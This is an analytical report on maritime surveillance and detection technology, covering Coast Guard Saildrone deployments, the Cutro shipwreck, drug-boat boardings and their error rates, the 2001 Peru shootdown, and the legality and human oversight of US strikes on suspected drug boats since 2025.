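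Military Times' *Coast Guard to deploy autonomous saildrones on Great Lakes* (2026) reports that the new office is meant to turn one-off demonstrations into everyday use. The U.S. Coast Guard says the 2025 budget law includes nearly $350 million for uncrewed and autonomous systems, and that it used $11.1 million of this in fiscal year 2025 to replace or expand critical systems.

The recommendation on experiments matters most for oversight because it could produce the detection rates that operators and planners lack. It is also the easiest to neglect when an office has a large budget and a mandate for speed. The Research and Development Center does not expect its result on AI detection curves until August 2030, a year after the V-BAT contract ends. Perry, who welcomed the new office, also told Congress that uncrewed vessels still need advances in computer vision, including "trustworthy sensing",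 and that AI struggles in unpredictable conditions with little training data. Those conditions include storms and night rescues.

The 2023 plan states that uncrewed systems "cannot perform missions alone" and describes them as a way to keep crews fresh until they are needed. A drone can find a survivor, but a boat or helicopter crew must still lift them out of the water.

### Six Saildrones on the Great Lakes

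In the Coast Guard's most closely documented recent deployment, six Saildrone Voyagers operated on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026. Each is a 33-foot uncrewed vessel with a rigid wing sail, solar panels and a small electric motor. It cruises at about 5 knots and can stay out for more than three months, according to DroneXL's *Coast Guard Deploys Saildrone Vessels on Great Lakes This Summer* (2026). The six were part of a contract for 16 vessels on the lakes and off the Northeast coast, which Saildrone (2026) says it signed in March. The contract was worth $15.5 million, or just under $1 million per vessel.

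Each Voyager carried marine radar, an AIS transceiver, weather instruments and an optical camera. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that human operators piloted the vessels around the clock from control centres in three time zones. Using several time zones could let more of the pilots work during their own daytime, which is a sensible precaution because fatigue affects watchkeeping.

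The Coast Guard has described the pilots' role in two ways. In May, Lauofo (2026) called the vessels autonomous in *Coast Guard Great Lakes District set to use autonomous sail drones* and wrote that the people monitoring them could "take manual control if needed", which puts the human on the loop. In November, the service called the vessels remotely piloted, which sounds more like a human in the loop. The working arrangement may not have changed. Both descriptions concern steering, and a pilot who keeps a Voyager from hitting a yacht is not necessarily looking for a capsized kayak. Neither account explains who examined the photographs.

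The sail drones took periodic still photographs and had no continuous video or facial recognition, according to BTPM's *Coast Guard sail drones will return to Great Lakes in 2027* (2026). The interval between photographs is not public, but it greatly affects how many boats the camera misses. If the camera can show a small boat up to one nautical mile away in any direction, a boat passing close by at 25 knots is in range for just under five minutes. With one photograph every ten minutes, the camera would miss it about half the time. Radar would detect some of what the camera missed, but a low fibreglass boat or a person in the water gives a weak radar return or none.

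Six vessels are also very few for 94,000 square miles of water (about 71,000 square nautical miles). If each had a sweep width of 5 nautical miles for a small boat, which is a generous guess, together they would effectively sweep 150 square nautical miles an hour. Reaching a coverage factor of 1 across the lakes would take nearly 20 days. With the manual's figure of 0.6 nautical miles for ship's lookouts seeking a person in the water, it would take more than five months. The vessels can watch a chosen route or stretch of border, but they can't keep watch over all of the lakes.

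The vessels' locations suggest that border surveillance took priority over rescue. In June, the district's program manager said that vessels were operating on Lakes Erie and Superior and would soon be on Lakes Huron and Ontario, according to Canadian Boating. The border with Canada runs through all four lakes. The list did not include Lake Michigan, which has many boaters who might need rescue but lies entirely in the United States.

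The Coast Guard claims four benefits, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The most convincing is the weather data, which is useful whether or not a Voyager detects anyone. A Voyager measures wind, waves, air pressure and water temperature where few other instruments exist, so before leaving the pier a crew can learn what conditions a capsized kayaker faces. Water temperature affects how long a person can survive, and SAROPS uses wind and current to determine where to search.

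The second claim is that the vessels help watchstanders spot emergencies faster, because a disabled boat stands out to someone who knows the normal traffic. This is plausible for a boat drifting towards shoals near a Voyager. To support the claim, the Coast Guard would need to show that watchstanders learned of emergencies sooner than they would have without the vessels. MarineLink's account of the season gives no figures for emergencies detected, false alarms, boats launched or people rescued.

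The other two claims are that the vessels help officers keep commercial fishing boats on their own side of the border, and that they spare crews from routine observation. In Breaking Defense's *Coast Guard, Saildrone team up in northern waters*, Saildrone's president makes the second point, describing an end to "wasting precious cycles or fuel just on scouring open ocean". A drop in patrol hours would be easy to measure, and it is a benefit if crews are better rested when a call comes. That benefit is not worth the harm if those patrols used to find people whom the Voyagers miss, so the Coast Guard should count both the hours saved and the people missed.

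It is also unclear whether software searched the photographs. Lauofo mentions AI only for avoiding collisions. Saildrone says that its vessels "identify and track vessel activity" and that the Coast Guard can send crews only when there is a "verified threat", but does not explain who verifies the threat or how. A watchstander's check is weak if it relies on one still photograph, and much stronger if it compares the photograph with radar, AIS and a call to the boat.

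BTPM also reports that the vessels were not designed to target, track or process the hull numbers of recreational boats. Boaters may welcome this limit on surveillance. The Coast Guard chose it for reasons other than technical necessity, since Murray lists reading markings among the capabilities of computer vision. The limit makes rescue slightly harder, because software that read hull numbers could search a week of photographs in minutes for a boat that a family had reported overdue.

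Privacy advocates want to know who controls the images. *Drone vessels now operating in the Northeast* (Idlebrook, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that the data belongs to the Coast Guard, which decides how to use, keep and disclose it. The spokesperson would not discuss the contract. Deleting pictures early protects boaters' privacy, but keeping them lets investigators check whether a Voyager photographed someone nobody noticed. Keeping them for a fixed period of a few weeks, with access limited to rescue and accident inquiries, would serve both privacy and rescue reasonably well.

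The vessels will return in spring 2027 for another evaluation. The Coast Guard could make it far more informative at little cost by setting test boats adrift at times the watchstanders don't know, in areas with and without a Voyager, and recording how long it takes someone to notice.

### Europe, Australia and Japan

In June 2025, four Saildrone Voyagers also worked for NATO, spending 12 days in the Gulf of Finland and the western Baltic, where they tracked hundreds of vessels a day in winds up to gale force and waves above 2 metres. Schuler (2025) reports in *Unmanned Saildrones Track Russian 'Shadow Fleet' During NATO Baltic Sea Operations* that they identified ships playing the enemy in an exercise, as well as real ships from the fleet that carries Russian oil in breach of sanctions. Faster uncrewed boats then went for a closer look. The account relies on the company's claims and includes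 only successes. Tankers are also the easiest targets at sea, so the demonstration supports using Voyagers to watch shipping but has little bearing on rescue.

The European Maritime Safety Agency provides drones to EU countries on request. Contractors fly them and stream the video to the national authority, whose staff decide what to do. With one type, the Tekever AR5, the operator can drop a life raft to a survivor before any boat arrives. The agency also runs software that monitors ships' broadcasts for unusual behaviour, such as two vessels meeting at sea or a ship that stops broadcasting, and alerts national staff according to rules they set. A migrant dinghy or small smuggling boat that never broadcasts will not trigger such an alert.

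Since 2021, Frontex has used a contractor to fly a large Heron drone from Malta. Frontex staff watch the video in Warsaw, hundreds of miles from the boats, and pass sightings to national rescue centres. They can consult specialists who would not fit aboard an aircraft. But Frontex has no rescue ships of its own to send, so for each sighting its staff must persuade an officer in another organisation, who has not watched the video, to respond.

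Australia's national maritime safety authority keeps four contractor-operated Challenger jets on standby to cover a search region of about a tenth of the Earth's surface. The makers of ViDAR have named these jets among the aircraft that carry it. The crew has windows, radar and rafts to drop, so a crew member can check a ViDAR mark by eye and act on it within minutes. Of all these arrangements, this one gives the human the best chance to catch a detector's error or see someone it missed.

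Britain's coastguard relies on contractors' helicopters and aeroplanes for search and rescue, and the government has used drones to watch for small boats in the Channel. On the night of November 23–24, 2021, when an inflatable boat sank and at least 27 people died, bad weather had grounded the surveillance flights, so even software that detected every boat in its images would have made no difference. Britain's marine accident investigators found that the lack of flights left the coastguard without an effective way to see what small boats were doing.

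The Japan Coast Guard began flying the SeaGuardian, a large long-range drone, in October 2022. It can fly for more than a day, with operators on the ground working in shifts. Crew fatigue therefore no longer limits the length of a flight, but there are several handovers, and each new operator has to learn from the last one which detections nobody has checked yet.

### Rescues that began with a detector

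Public accounts of these systems describe many vessels found, but no clear case at sea in which software first detected a person whom a crew then rescued. Saildrone says it has supported safety-of-life missions with the Coast Guard since 2023, but it doesn't describe any of them. Such rescues may well have happened without being reported, since operators have little reason to record whether they or the software detected a person first.

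People sometimes credit the software with rescues that began without it. In January 2018, lifeguards at Lennox Head, Australia, used a drone to drop an inflatable float to two teenagers in heavy surf. The drone belonged to a program that was also developing software to spot sharks, but a member of the public had raised the alarm and a lifeguard flew the drone. The case shows that a drone can get a float to swimmers very quickly, but it did not test automatic detection.

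Software made the first sighting in a well-documented search on land. In July 2025, Italian mountain rescuers used drones to photograph the slopes of Monviso, where they were looking for a climber who had disappeared the previous September. The software searched more than 2,000 pictures for unusual colours and marked a red spot, which turned out to be his helmet. Rescuers ruled out other marks and flew a drone back to confirm the find before a helicopter crew recovered his body. Searching the pictures by eye could have taken far longer. But the rescuers had still images, a motionless target and time to check, and a crew looking for a swimmer cannot count on any of these.

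Successes like this one show that a system can work and can save people hours of looking, but like Richardson's sighting reports, they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Suppose a coastguard announces three rescues that began with a detector. The software's recall would be 75% if the aircraft had flown over four people in distress, but under 8% if it had flown over forty.

Agencies could use records they already have, or could easily keep, to estimate how often detectors miss people. Whenever someone is found alive or dead by other means, an investigator could use SAROPS to reconstruct the person's drift, check whether an aircraft with a detector had passed overhead, and review the saved video. Each pass would count as a hit or a miss. The sample would probably overstate the detection rate because it leaves out people who were never found, who are likely to be the hardest to see.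 It would still be much better than a list of successes. Agencies would need to save the full video, not just the drone's own detections.

The US weather agency, whose satellites relay signals from emergency beacons, publishes a yearly count of the people rescued after a beacon alert. Coast guards could publish the same count for detectors, along with the number of false alarms and known misses.

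### The shipwreck at Cutro

At about 10:30 p.m. on February 25, 2023, a Frontex patrol aircraft found a wooden boat roughly 40 nautical miles off Calabria, in southern Italy. The boat had sailed from Turkey with about 200 people aboard. About five and a half hours later, it broke up on a shoal close to the beach at Steccato di Cutro. At least 94 people died, more than 30 of them children.

A Frontex surveillance aircraft found the boat. Frontex later said the crew saw one person on deck and no signs of distress, as the boat was moving under its own power. But the thermal camera detected considerable heat from openings at the bow, and there were other signs that people might be below deck. The crew reported seeing no lifejackets. Frontex sent the Italian authorities infrared images and the boat's position, course and speed, and the aircraft stayed until it ran low on fuel.

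The Italian authorities treated the boat as a police matter. The Guardia di Finanza, a police force that deals with smuggling, sent two patrol boats to intercept it, but rough seas forced both to turn back. The coast guard, which had the Frontex report and vessels better suited to bad weather, did not launch a rescue until the boat had been wrecked. Ministers later told parliament that Frontex had not reported a boat in distress.

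AI played no known part in the case. According to public accounts, people aboard the aircraft and at Frontex interpreted the thermal images, and Italian officers decided what kind of event it was.

Better detection software would probably not have changed the outcome. A detector would have correctly labelled the boat and perhaps the one person on deck. A count based on those labels would have been one person, when about 200 were aboard. The most important evidence was a warm patch in the hull, which maritime detectors are not trained to recognise. An officer who trusted the software's count might have been even less inclined to send a rescue boat than one who looked at the image and wondered about the heat.

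The failure was in the inference drawn from the image. Frontex's statement that it saw no signs of distress was arguably too narrow, because the EU rules for its sea patrols list a wider set of factors. A boat in bad weather, with no lifejackets visible and possibly a crowd below deck, also seems to raise enough doubt about people's safety to meet the threshold for the search and rescue convention's uncertainty phase.

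Italian courts have convicted several men of smuggling the passengers. Prosecutors in Crotone separately investigated the official response, and in July 2025 a judge ordered four Guardia di Finanza officers and two coast guard officers to stand trial for negligent shipwreck and manslaughter. The prosecutors allege that the officers failed to gather and share the information that would have led to a rescue. The court set the first hearing for January 2026.

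The boat was suspected of smuggling and was also a danger to the people on it, and treating it as a smuggling case determined which vessels were sent out. An agency can guard against this without AI by requiring a rescue coordinator to review every interception of a boat that may be carrying passengers, and by sending a vessel that can handle the weather, however the boat is classified.

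## Drug interdiction: from a detected boat to a boarding or a strike

Before September 2025, US forces that found a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean or the eastern Pacific normally tried to stop and search it. If the suspicion was wrong, the crew could leave. Since then, the US military has also been destroying such boats from the air, which kills most of the people aboard and sinks most of the evidence. The images that lead an aircraft to a boat may look the same in both cases, but only a boarding lets someone check the cargo before the crew is seriously harmed.

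### The steps to a boarding

Joint Interagency Task Force South, a unit in Key West, Florida, searches for smugglers under US Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, the task force combines intelligence with ships and aircraft from the Navy, the Coast Guard, Customs and Border Protection and allied countries. When it detects a smuggling run, it hands the information and control of the ships and aircraft to a law enforcement agency, usually the Coast Guard. US law generally bars the military from police work, so even on a Navy ship, a Coast Guard team holds the authority to board a suspected smuggling boat and detain its crew.

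Intelligence about a smuggling run usually comes before any image of the boat. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *FY22 USCG GPRA Measure Definitions*, planners rate each day that a cutter spends with the task force by the chance of an interdiction, based largely on intelligence. The top rating requires a cutter in position, a particular case to pursue and a patrol aircraft assigned to it. An operator who sees a speedboat on the screen therefore often has a reason to expect one there. The intelligence raises the share of detected boats that are smuggling, but it also leads the operator to expect a smuggler.

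The aircrew then tracks the boat and tries to identify it from its hull, engines, fuel drums, packages, flag and name. If it still looks suspicious, the cutter launches a small boat, a helicopter or both. Officers use radio, loudspeaker and flashing lights to order the crew to stop. If the boat keeps going, they can fire warning shots and then shoot at the engines.

The Coast Guard's helicopter interdiction squadron specialises in this kind of disabling fire, and passed its 1,000th interdiction in 2025, according to the Coast Guard Foundation (2025). Shooting at an outboard motor from a moving helicopter endangers the people sitting in front of the motor. Even so, in the 13 months ending in October 2025, the Coast Guard stopped 212 suspected drug boats, used non-lethal force 105 times to warn or disable boats, and never used lethal force.

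The Coast Guard generally needs consent from the country where a foreign boat is registered before searching it on the high seas, unless the boat has no nationality. The boarding team checks the boat's papers, searches it and tests any suspicious substance with a field kit. A positive result is preliminary, so a laboratory has to confirm it before a trial. US prosecutors can charge people for smuggling drugs on the high seas even if the cargo was bound for another country.

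At trial, defence lawyers can challenge the officers' account, but fewer cases now get that far. *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (2026), a post on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, quotes a New York Times report that the government has been releasing or deporting captured crews. An agent told the newspaper it was contradictory for the government to treat people in these boats as dangerous enough to kill but too minor to prosecute once captured. If prosecutors drop the cases, the boarding team's report may be the only check on whether the original suspicion was right.

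### How often boardings find no drugs

The best public figures come from a letter that the head of the Coast Guard sent to Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who opposes the strikes. Malashenko (2025) reproduces the letter in *Fact Check*. The letter covers boats heading towards the United States that the Coast Guard's own vessels stopped between September 1, 2024 and October 7, 2025.

| Where the Coast Guard stopped them | Boats | No contraband aboard | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
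|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean, included in the total | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela, included in the Caribbean | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The last two columns give a rough range for how often the Coast Guard stopped the wrong boat. The 19% figure is probably too high because some crews found without contraband may have thrown it overboard during the chase. The 11% figure is closer to the share of crews that were innocent, although a smuggler returning home with an empty boat might also appear to have committed no crime.

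Critics of the strikes have quoted these numbers, not always correctly. One social media post claimed that 79% of the boats had no drugs, which reverses the result. Paul said that 21% of the boats stopped off Venezuela had none. Malashenko calls this a slight miscalculation of the overall figure, but it matches the 3 out of 14 for Venezuela. With only 14 boats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 48%, so the rate for Venezuela is very uncertain. For all 212 boats, the interval runs from about 15% to 25%.

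*Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches come up empty?* (Putterman, 2025) reports that the Coast Guard counted "drug disruptions" in 91 of 125 interdictions in fiscal year 2024, or 73%, up from 59% in 2021. Putterman concludes that 27% of the boardings found no drugs. But the Coast Guard did not explain to her what "drug disruptions" means, so the figures may measure something other than how often boardings found drugs.

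The Coast Guard introduced its interdiction success rate at about the same time, with the same 80% goal. The rate is the share of attempted interdictions that end in a boarding, whether or not the team finds contraband. If Putterman's figures come from this measure, the missing 27% are mostly boats that got away. Similarly, the 90% success rate in Naval News' *USCG Discloses 90% Interdiction Success Rate for Pursuits* is the share of chased boats that the Coast Guard caught, and it doesn't show whether any of them had drugs on board.

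The Coast Guard's records are also incomplete. The Homeland Security inspector general found that 58% of its counter-drug case files from fiscal years 2021 to 2023 had no seizure results, according to Fox News' *Coast Guard rescues stranded boaters after vessel capsizes*. A researcher trying to match old sensor images with boarding results would therefore often find no result in the file. The letter to Paul covers a later period, and the inspector general's finding doesn't show that its totals are wrong.

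The 212 boats had already passed through intelligence, tracking and visual identification, and the count excludes the false suspicions that officers dropped along the way. Even after this human checking, about one boat in nine carried a crew that had committed no apparent crime. These figures therefore don't measure the precision of a detector, and a detector's raw marks would almost certainly be wrong far more often.

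### Boardings as a source of ground truth

Someone has to search the boat to find out whether an image showed a smuggler, so boarding results are the only sound labels for testing a system meant to identify smuggling. They could also show officers how far to trust their own judgement. Suppose officers wrote down, before each boarding, how likely the boat was to be carrying drugs. If they gave 90% for 50 boats and found drugs on 35, they would know that drugs were on only 70% of the boats they had rated at 90%.

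Boarding results cannot show how many smugglers the system misses, because nobody searches the boats it doesn't flag. The Coast Guard's main measure of success has the same limit, because it compares the cocaine the service removes with the known flow through the region, which excludes loads that no agency noticed. GAO found that even by this measure, the Coast Guard missed its target every year from 2015 to 2024, after lowering the target three times.

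Boarding a small random sample of boats that the system had rated as innocent would help show how many carry drugs, but stopping crews without suspicion is intrusive and often unlawful on the high seas. The routine boardings that officers already make for fisheries and safety checks are a more practical source of data. If none of 300 such boats carried drugs, the true rate among similar boats would probably be below 1%.

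Images sometimes replace a search. When a crew throws bales into the sea, analysts estimate how much was aboard using video of the chase, intelligence and any recovered bales. Agencies review these estimates together every quarter, and the U.S. Coast Guard describes strict rules against inflating them. This is a reasonable way to count lost cargo when there is film of people dumping it, but it wouldn't work for a boat that exploded before anyone had seen what was inside.

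The supply of ground truth depends on cutters. In fiscal year 2021, the Coast Guard provided 96% of the cutter support the task force requested and made 218 drug seizures. By 2023, after moving ships to intercept migrants, it provided half of the requested support and made 112 seizures. Allied countries partly filled the gap. Better detection software would not have made up for the missing cutters, because detecting more boats is of limited use when nobody is nearby to stop them. More detections might even add to the pressure for a quicker way of dealing with the boats.

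### Satellites, uncrewed vessels and a change of mission

Southern Command has a tool called PISCES for detecting ships in satellite images. Such tools can help operators decide where to send an aircraft, but, as with the satellite image of a fishing vessel off Alaska, the boat may be far away by the time anyone arrives. The aircrew may well find a similar open boat and mistake it for the one in the image. Officers would then stop the wrong crew, even if the detector and the operator had both correctly identified what was in view.

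Uncrewed vessels can stay in one place and watch continuously. In 2023, the US Navy's SCOUT exercise tested uncrewed and commercial technology for helping the task force find smugglers. Another test took place in the Mona Passage, the strait between Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic. A strait suits slow vessels much better than open sea because smugglers have to come to them. The passage is about 70 nautical miles wide. Closing the line would take 18 vessels if each could reliably detect a go-fast boat within 2 nautical miles on either side, or 7 if the range were 5 nautical miles. Testers therefore most need to publish the detection range for a low fibreglass boat in choppy water.

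In January 2025, the Navy's Fourth Fleet announced Operation Southern Spear, which would use uncrewed boats and aircraft, including Saildrones, to help detect and monitor drug trafficking. These craft would work with Coast Guard cutters and the task force's operations centre. This fitted the old process, since the new equipment would find boats and the Coast Guard would still board them.

By November 2025, after more than two months of air strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was using the same name for a military campaign against what he called narco-terrorists. The Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command followed in 2026. The change in purpose shows how easily equipment meant to guide officers to a boat could be used to guide a weapon to it, with no change to the detector and no new test of its error rate. It doesn't show that data from the Saildrones led to any strike.

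### The missionary aircraft over Peru

The best-documented failure of human safeguards in drug interdiction involved aircraft. In the 1990s, the United States helped Peru intercept small aircraft carrying cocaine paste. A 1994 US law allowed this help only if the president determined that Peru had procedures to protect innocent people, including an effective way to identify and warn an aircraft before using force.

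The procedures had three phases. First, the crews had to identify the aircraft, which included checking its registration and flight plan, and use radio and visual signals to order it to land. If the pilot did not respond, the fighter could fire warning shots. It could shoot to disable the aircraft only after firing them, and only with a Peruvian commander's approval.

On April 20, 2001, a surveillance plane working for the CIA found a small floatplane over the Amazon. It belonged to American Baptist missionaries. The surveillance crew were American contractors and a Peruvian officer, who relayed messages to a Peruvian fighter and to commanders on the ground. Nobody checked the registration number painted on the floatplane against the records before the fighter opened fire. The radio warnings did not go out on the frequency the missionaries' pilot was using to talk to a control tower. The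 survivors said they saw no visual signals and noticed no warning shots. The gunfire killed Veronica Bowers and her baby daughter, Charity, and wounded the pilot, who landed on the river.

The Americans on the surveillance plane had doubts before the shooting. Recordings show them remarking that the floatplane was flying high and not trying to escape, and one recommended following it instead of attacking. But they had no authority over the fighter, and they and the Peruvian officer had trouble understanding each other. The floatplane's pilot was heard on the radio too late to prevent the shooting.

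A joint US and Peruvian inquiry reported in August 2001 that overloaded communications, language problems and cumbersome procedures had contributed. It also found that the two countries had let the safeguards become less detailed over the years. In 2008, the CIA's inspector general concluded that crews had routinely skipped required steps in earlier shootdowns, and that in many cases fighters had fired within two or three minutes of sighting the aircraft. CIA officers had known about the violations and tolerated them. The agency disciplined 16 people in 2010.

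Formally, this system had more human oversight than most proposals for AI. Several people watched the target, and a commander approved the use of force. But the commander relied on others to have identified the target, and the people with the best view could not stop the attack. Each earlier shootdown that caused no scandal had also made the shortcuts seem safe. Shortcuts could come to seem safe with a detector too, if operators confirm its marks for years and rarely learn which ones were wrong.

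When similar flights resumed in Colombia in 2003, the two governments added safety monitors to make sure crews followed the steps. A boat strike could have such a monitor too, preferably someone who can halt the attack and whose career does not depend on the number of boats destroyed.

### The strikes since September 2025

The first US air strike on a suspected drug boat killed 11 people on September 2, 2025. The latest known strike killed six in the Caribbean on November 30, 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes it as the 73rd disclosed attack and cites death tolls of at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from United Press International.

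Strike counts differ partly because reporters have to compile them from military announcements. In September 2026, CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) counted 69 strikes, while The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat* (2026) counted the same attack as the 70th. Reporters might also count an attack on several boats once or more than once. The disagreement is too small to put the scale of the campaign in doubt.

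The military's announcements refer to known smuggling routes and to intelligence, and usually come with a short video of the boat exploding. After the November strike, Southern Command wrote that "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat was involved in drug trafficking. It did not name the dead, give their nationality or identify the drugs.

A known smuggling route is weak evidence by itself, because fishing boats and ferries use the same water. Video of the September 2026 strike adds little. The Maritime Executive noticed a large second explosion, but a boat carrying drums of petrol for a long trip could explode the same way with or without cocaine. Southern Command called the target a go-fast vessel. The magazine noted that it was moving at moderate speed and had a canopy or a cluttered deck, unlike most stripped-down go-fast boats. It may still have been smuggling, but if people can disagree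 about the type of boat in a clear video, the label should not count for much in a decision to fire.

Some independent evidence supports the military's suspicions. Associated Press reporters visited a part of Venezuela that some of the boats had left from and identified four of the dead. In their story, carried by Fortune (2025), residents and relatives described the men mostly as labourers or fishermen who earned $500 a trip. This suggests they were carrying drugs, but as hired hands rather than the cartel members or terrorists officials had described.

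US forces still stop some boats without killing anyone. In September 2026, Marines boarded two boats in the eastern Pacific that were supplying smugglers with fuel, removed the crews, handed them to Ecuador and blew up the empty boats. According to The Maritime Executive, the strikes are lethal when only aircraft are involved, but not when boarding teams take part. If so, whether a crew lives may depend more on which US forces are nearby than on the strength of the evidence against the crew.

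### Who identifies the targets

Officials have said more about who gives the orders than about how anyone identifies the boats. The announcement of the strikes on December 30, 2025 said Hegseth had directed them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats* (2025). The announcements in September and November 2026 named Southern Command instead. Task & Purpose's *US carries out first strike on alleged drug boat in 2026* (2026) cites reports that the earlier strikes ran under the authority of Special Operations Command, which controls the military's elite units. These accounts could all be true, since a secretary can authorise a campaign while one command chooses the targets and another provides the aircraft.

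Less information is available about the standard of proof. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said after a classified briefing in October 2025 that officials had told lawmakers they did not need to identify the people aboard a boat before striking it, only to connect the boat to one of the groups on the government's list. A Southern Command spokesperson told CBS News that the command could not discuss sources or methods for reasons of operational security (*1 killed, 2 survive U.S. strike on boat in eastern Pacific*).

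That is a legitimate reason not to reveal an informant or an intercepted phone. But it doesn't explain why the military couldn't publish a general standard, such as how many independent sources it requires, or let an outside body with security clearance review a sample of cases.

It is also unclear whether AI identifies any of the targets. Southern Command's announcements of the September and November 2026 strikes do not mention it. Given the command's interest in ship-detection software and uncrewed vessels, it would not be surprising if software had helped to find some of the boats. Finding a boat is a long way from establishing that it is carrying drugs, though, and intercepted calls or informants may have provided most of the evidence. The strikes are therefore not evidence of how well or badly AI selects targets. An investigator would need to know:

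- which sensor or source first pointed to the boat, and whether any software ranked or filtered the possibilities;
- whether anyone watched the boat without a break from its departure to the strike;
- what connected this particular boat to drugs, apart from its type, speed and route;
- who could have stopped the strike, and what they were able to see.

If the 73 strikes had the same error rate as the Coast Guard's 212 interdictions, about 14 would have hit boats with no contraband, including about 8 whose crews had committed no apparent crime. This is not an estimate of what happened, because the two groups of boats may differ. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Putterman that people about to fire may demand much more certainty than people about to board. But the error rate could also be higher for strikes, because a boarding team can call off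 a mistake at the last moment, when it would be too late to stop a missile.

Even a very high standard leaves a real risk of error when there are many strikes. If each of the 73 strikes had a 99% chance of hitting an actual smuggler, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one hit the wrong boat would be 52% (1 − 0.99⁷³). Nobody outside the government can tell whether the actual accuracy is above or below 99%, and the government may not know either, because it has destroyed most of the boats it would need to search.

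### Survivors in the water

A person who survives a strike is both a suspect and someone in need of rescue, and US forces have dealt with survivors in very different ways:

| Strike | Survivors | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | 2 | A second US strike killed them |
| October 2025, Caribbean | 2 | The Navy picked them up, and they went home and were freed |
| October 2025, near Mexico | 1 | Mexico searched and declared the person lost at sea |
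| December 30, 2025 | 4 | The Coast Guard searched for four days and then stopped |
| January 23, 2026 | 1 | Southern Command notified the Coast Guard |
| May 2026, two strikes | 1 and 2 | Southern Command notified the Coast Guard |

The follow-up strike on September 2 caused the most controversy. The administration confirmed the strike in December 2025, after the Washington Post reported it. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to carry out the operation and that Bradley had acted lawfully in ordering the second strike.

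Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the two men were trying to turn over a boat full of drugs so they could continue. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said he saw two people in clear distress with a wrecked boat and no way to move. Their politics may explain some of the disagreement, but it also shows how little people can tell about intent from an image, even when they have plenty of time, the full recording and no software interpreting it for them.

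In later cases, Southern Command has called the Coast Guard. CBS News' *Pentagon says one survivor after latest strike on alleged drug boat* reports that it did so "immediately" in May 2026. This is clearly better than a second strike, and the search has an advantage that most lack, because the military knows exactly where the person entered the water.

The advantage disappears quickly if rescuers are far away. If the uncertainty about the survivor's drift grows by half a nautical mile every hour, after 6 hours the person could be anywhere in an area of 28 square nautical miles, which a helicopter searching at the manual's rate of 9 square nautical miles an hour could cover in about 3 hours. After 24 hours, the area would be 452 square nautical miles and the search would take 50 hours. An aircraft that stayed overhead after the strike and kept its camera on the survivor would make most of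 that search unnecessary, and one that could drop a raft would help even more. A military that plans strikes at sea could prepare for this and keep a rescue vessel close by.

### The legal dispute

The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations. On this view, the crews are unlawful combatants, and the military may attack them without first trying to arrest them. Officials call the strikes self-defence against groups whose drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the cargo as a lawful military target because drug sales pay for the cartels' weapons and violence. The administration also told Congress that the law limiting the president's use of force without congressional approval did not apply, because the strikes put no US troops in serious danger.

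Most specialists in international law who have commented publicly reject this. They argue that selling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack, and that the cartels are not fighting the United States in the sustained, organised way that the law of armed conflict requires. They also argue that police may kill a suspect only to prevent an imminent threat to life. In September 2026, Ben Saul, a United Nations human rights expert, called the strikes unlawful and said they could plausibly amount to crimes against humanity, according to *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), an article on the small news site Freedom Bunker that cites Task & Purpose.

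The follow-up strike is difficult to defend even on the administration's own terms. The law of war protects shipwrecked people unless they keep fighting, and the Defense Department's manual gives firing on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. The defence therefore depends on whether the two men were still taking part in hostilities, which is why the content of the video was so important.

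The two sides also disagree about what happens when the intelligence is wrong. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake may not have broken the law. Under the law that governs police, killing an unarmed person who posed no immediate threat would normally be unlawful, even if that person was a smuggler. Requiring stronger evidence before a strike makes the choice between these two bodies of law matter less to an innocent fishing crew. The choice still matters a great deal to a hired boatman who is carrying cocaine.

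Lawsuits may make some of the evidence public. In January 2026, the families of two Trinidadian men killed in an October 2025 strike sued the US government for wrongful death. In November, Ecuadorian fishermen filed what Freedom Bunker describes as the first lawsuit by survivors. They allege that two armed drones from a US vessel hit their boat in March, severely burning two of the 17 crew. Freedom Bunker reports that Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband. No court has yet tested the claim. If it is true, the navy had already done the one check that could settle what the boat was carrying, and the people who attacked the boat either did not receive the result or attacked anyway.
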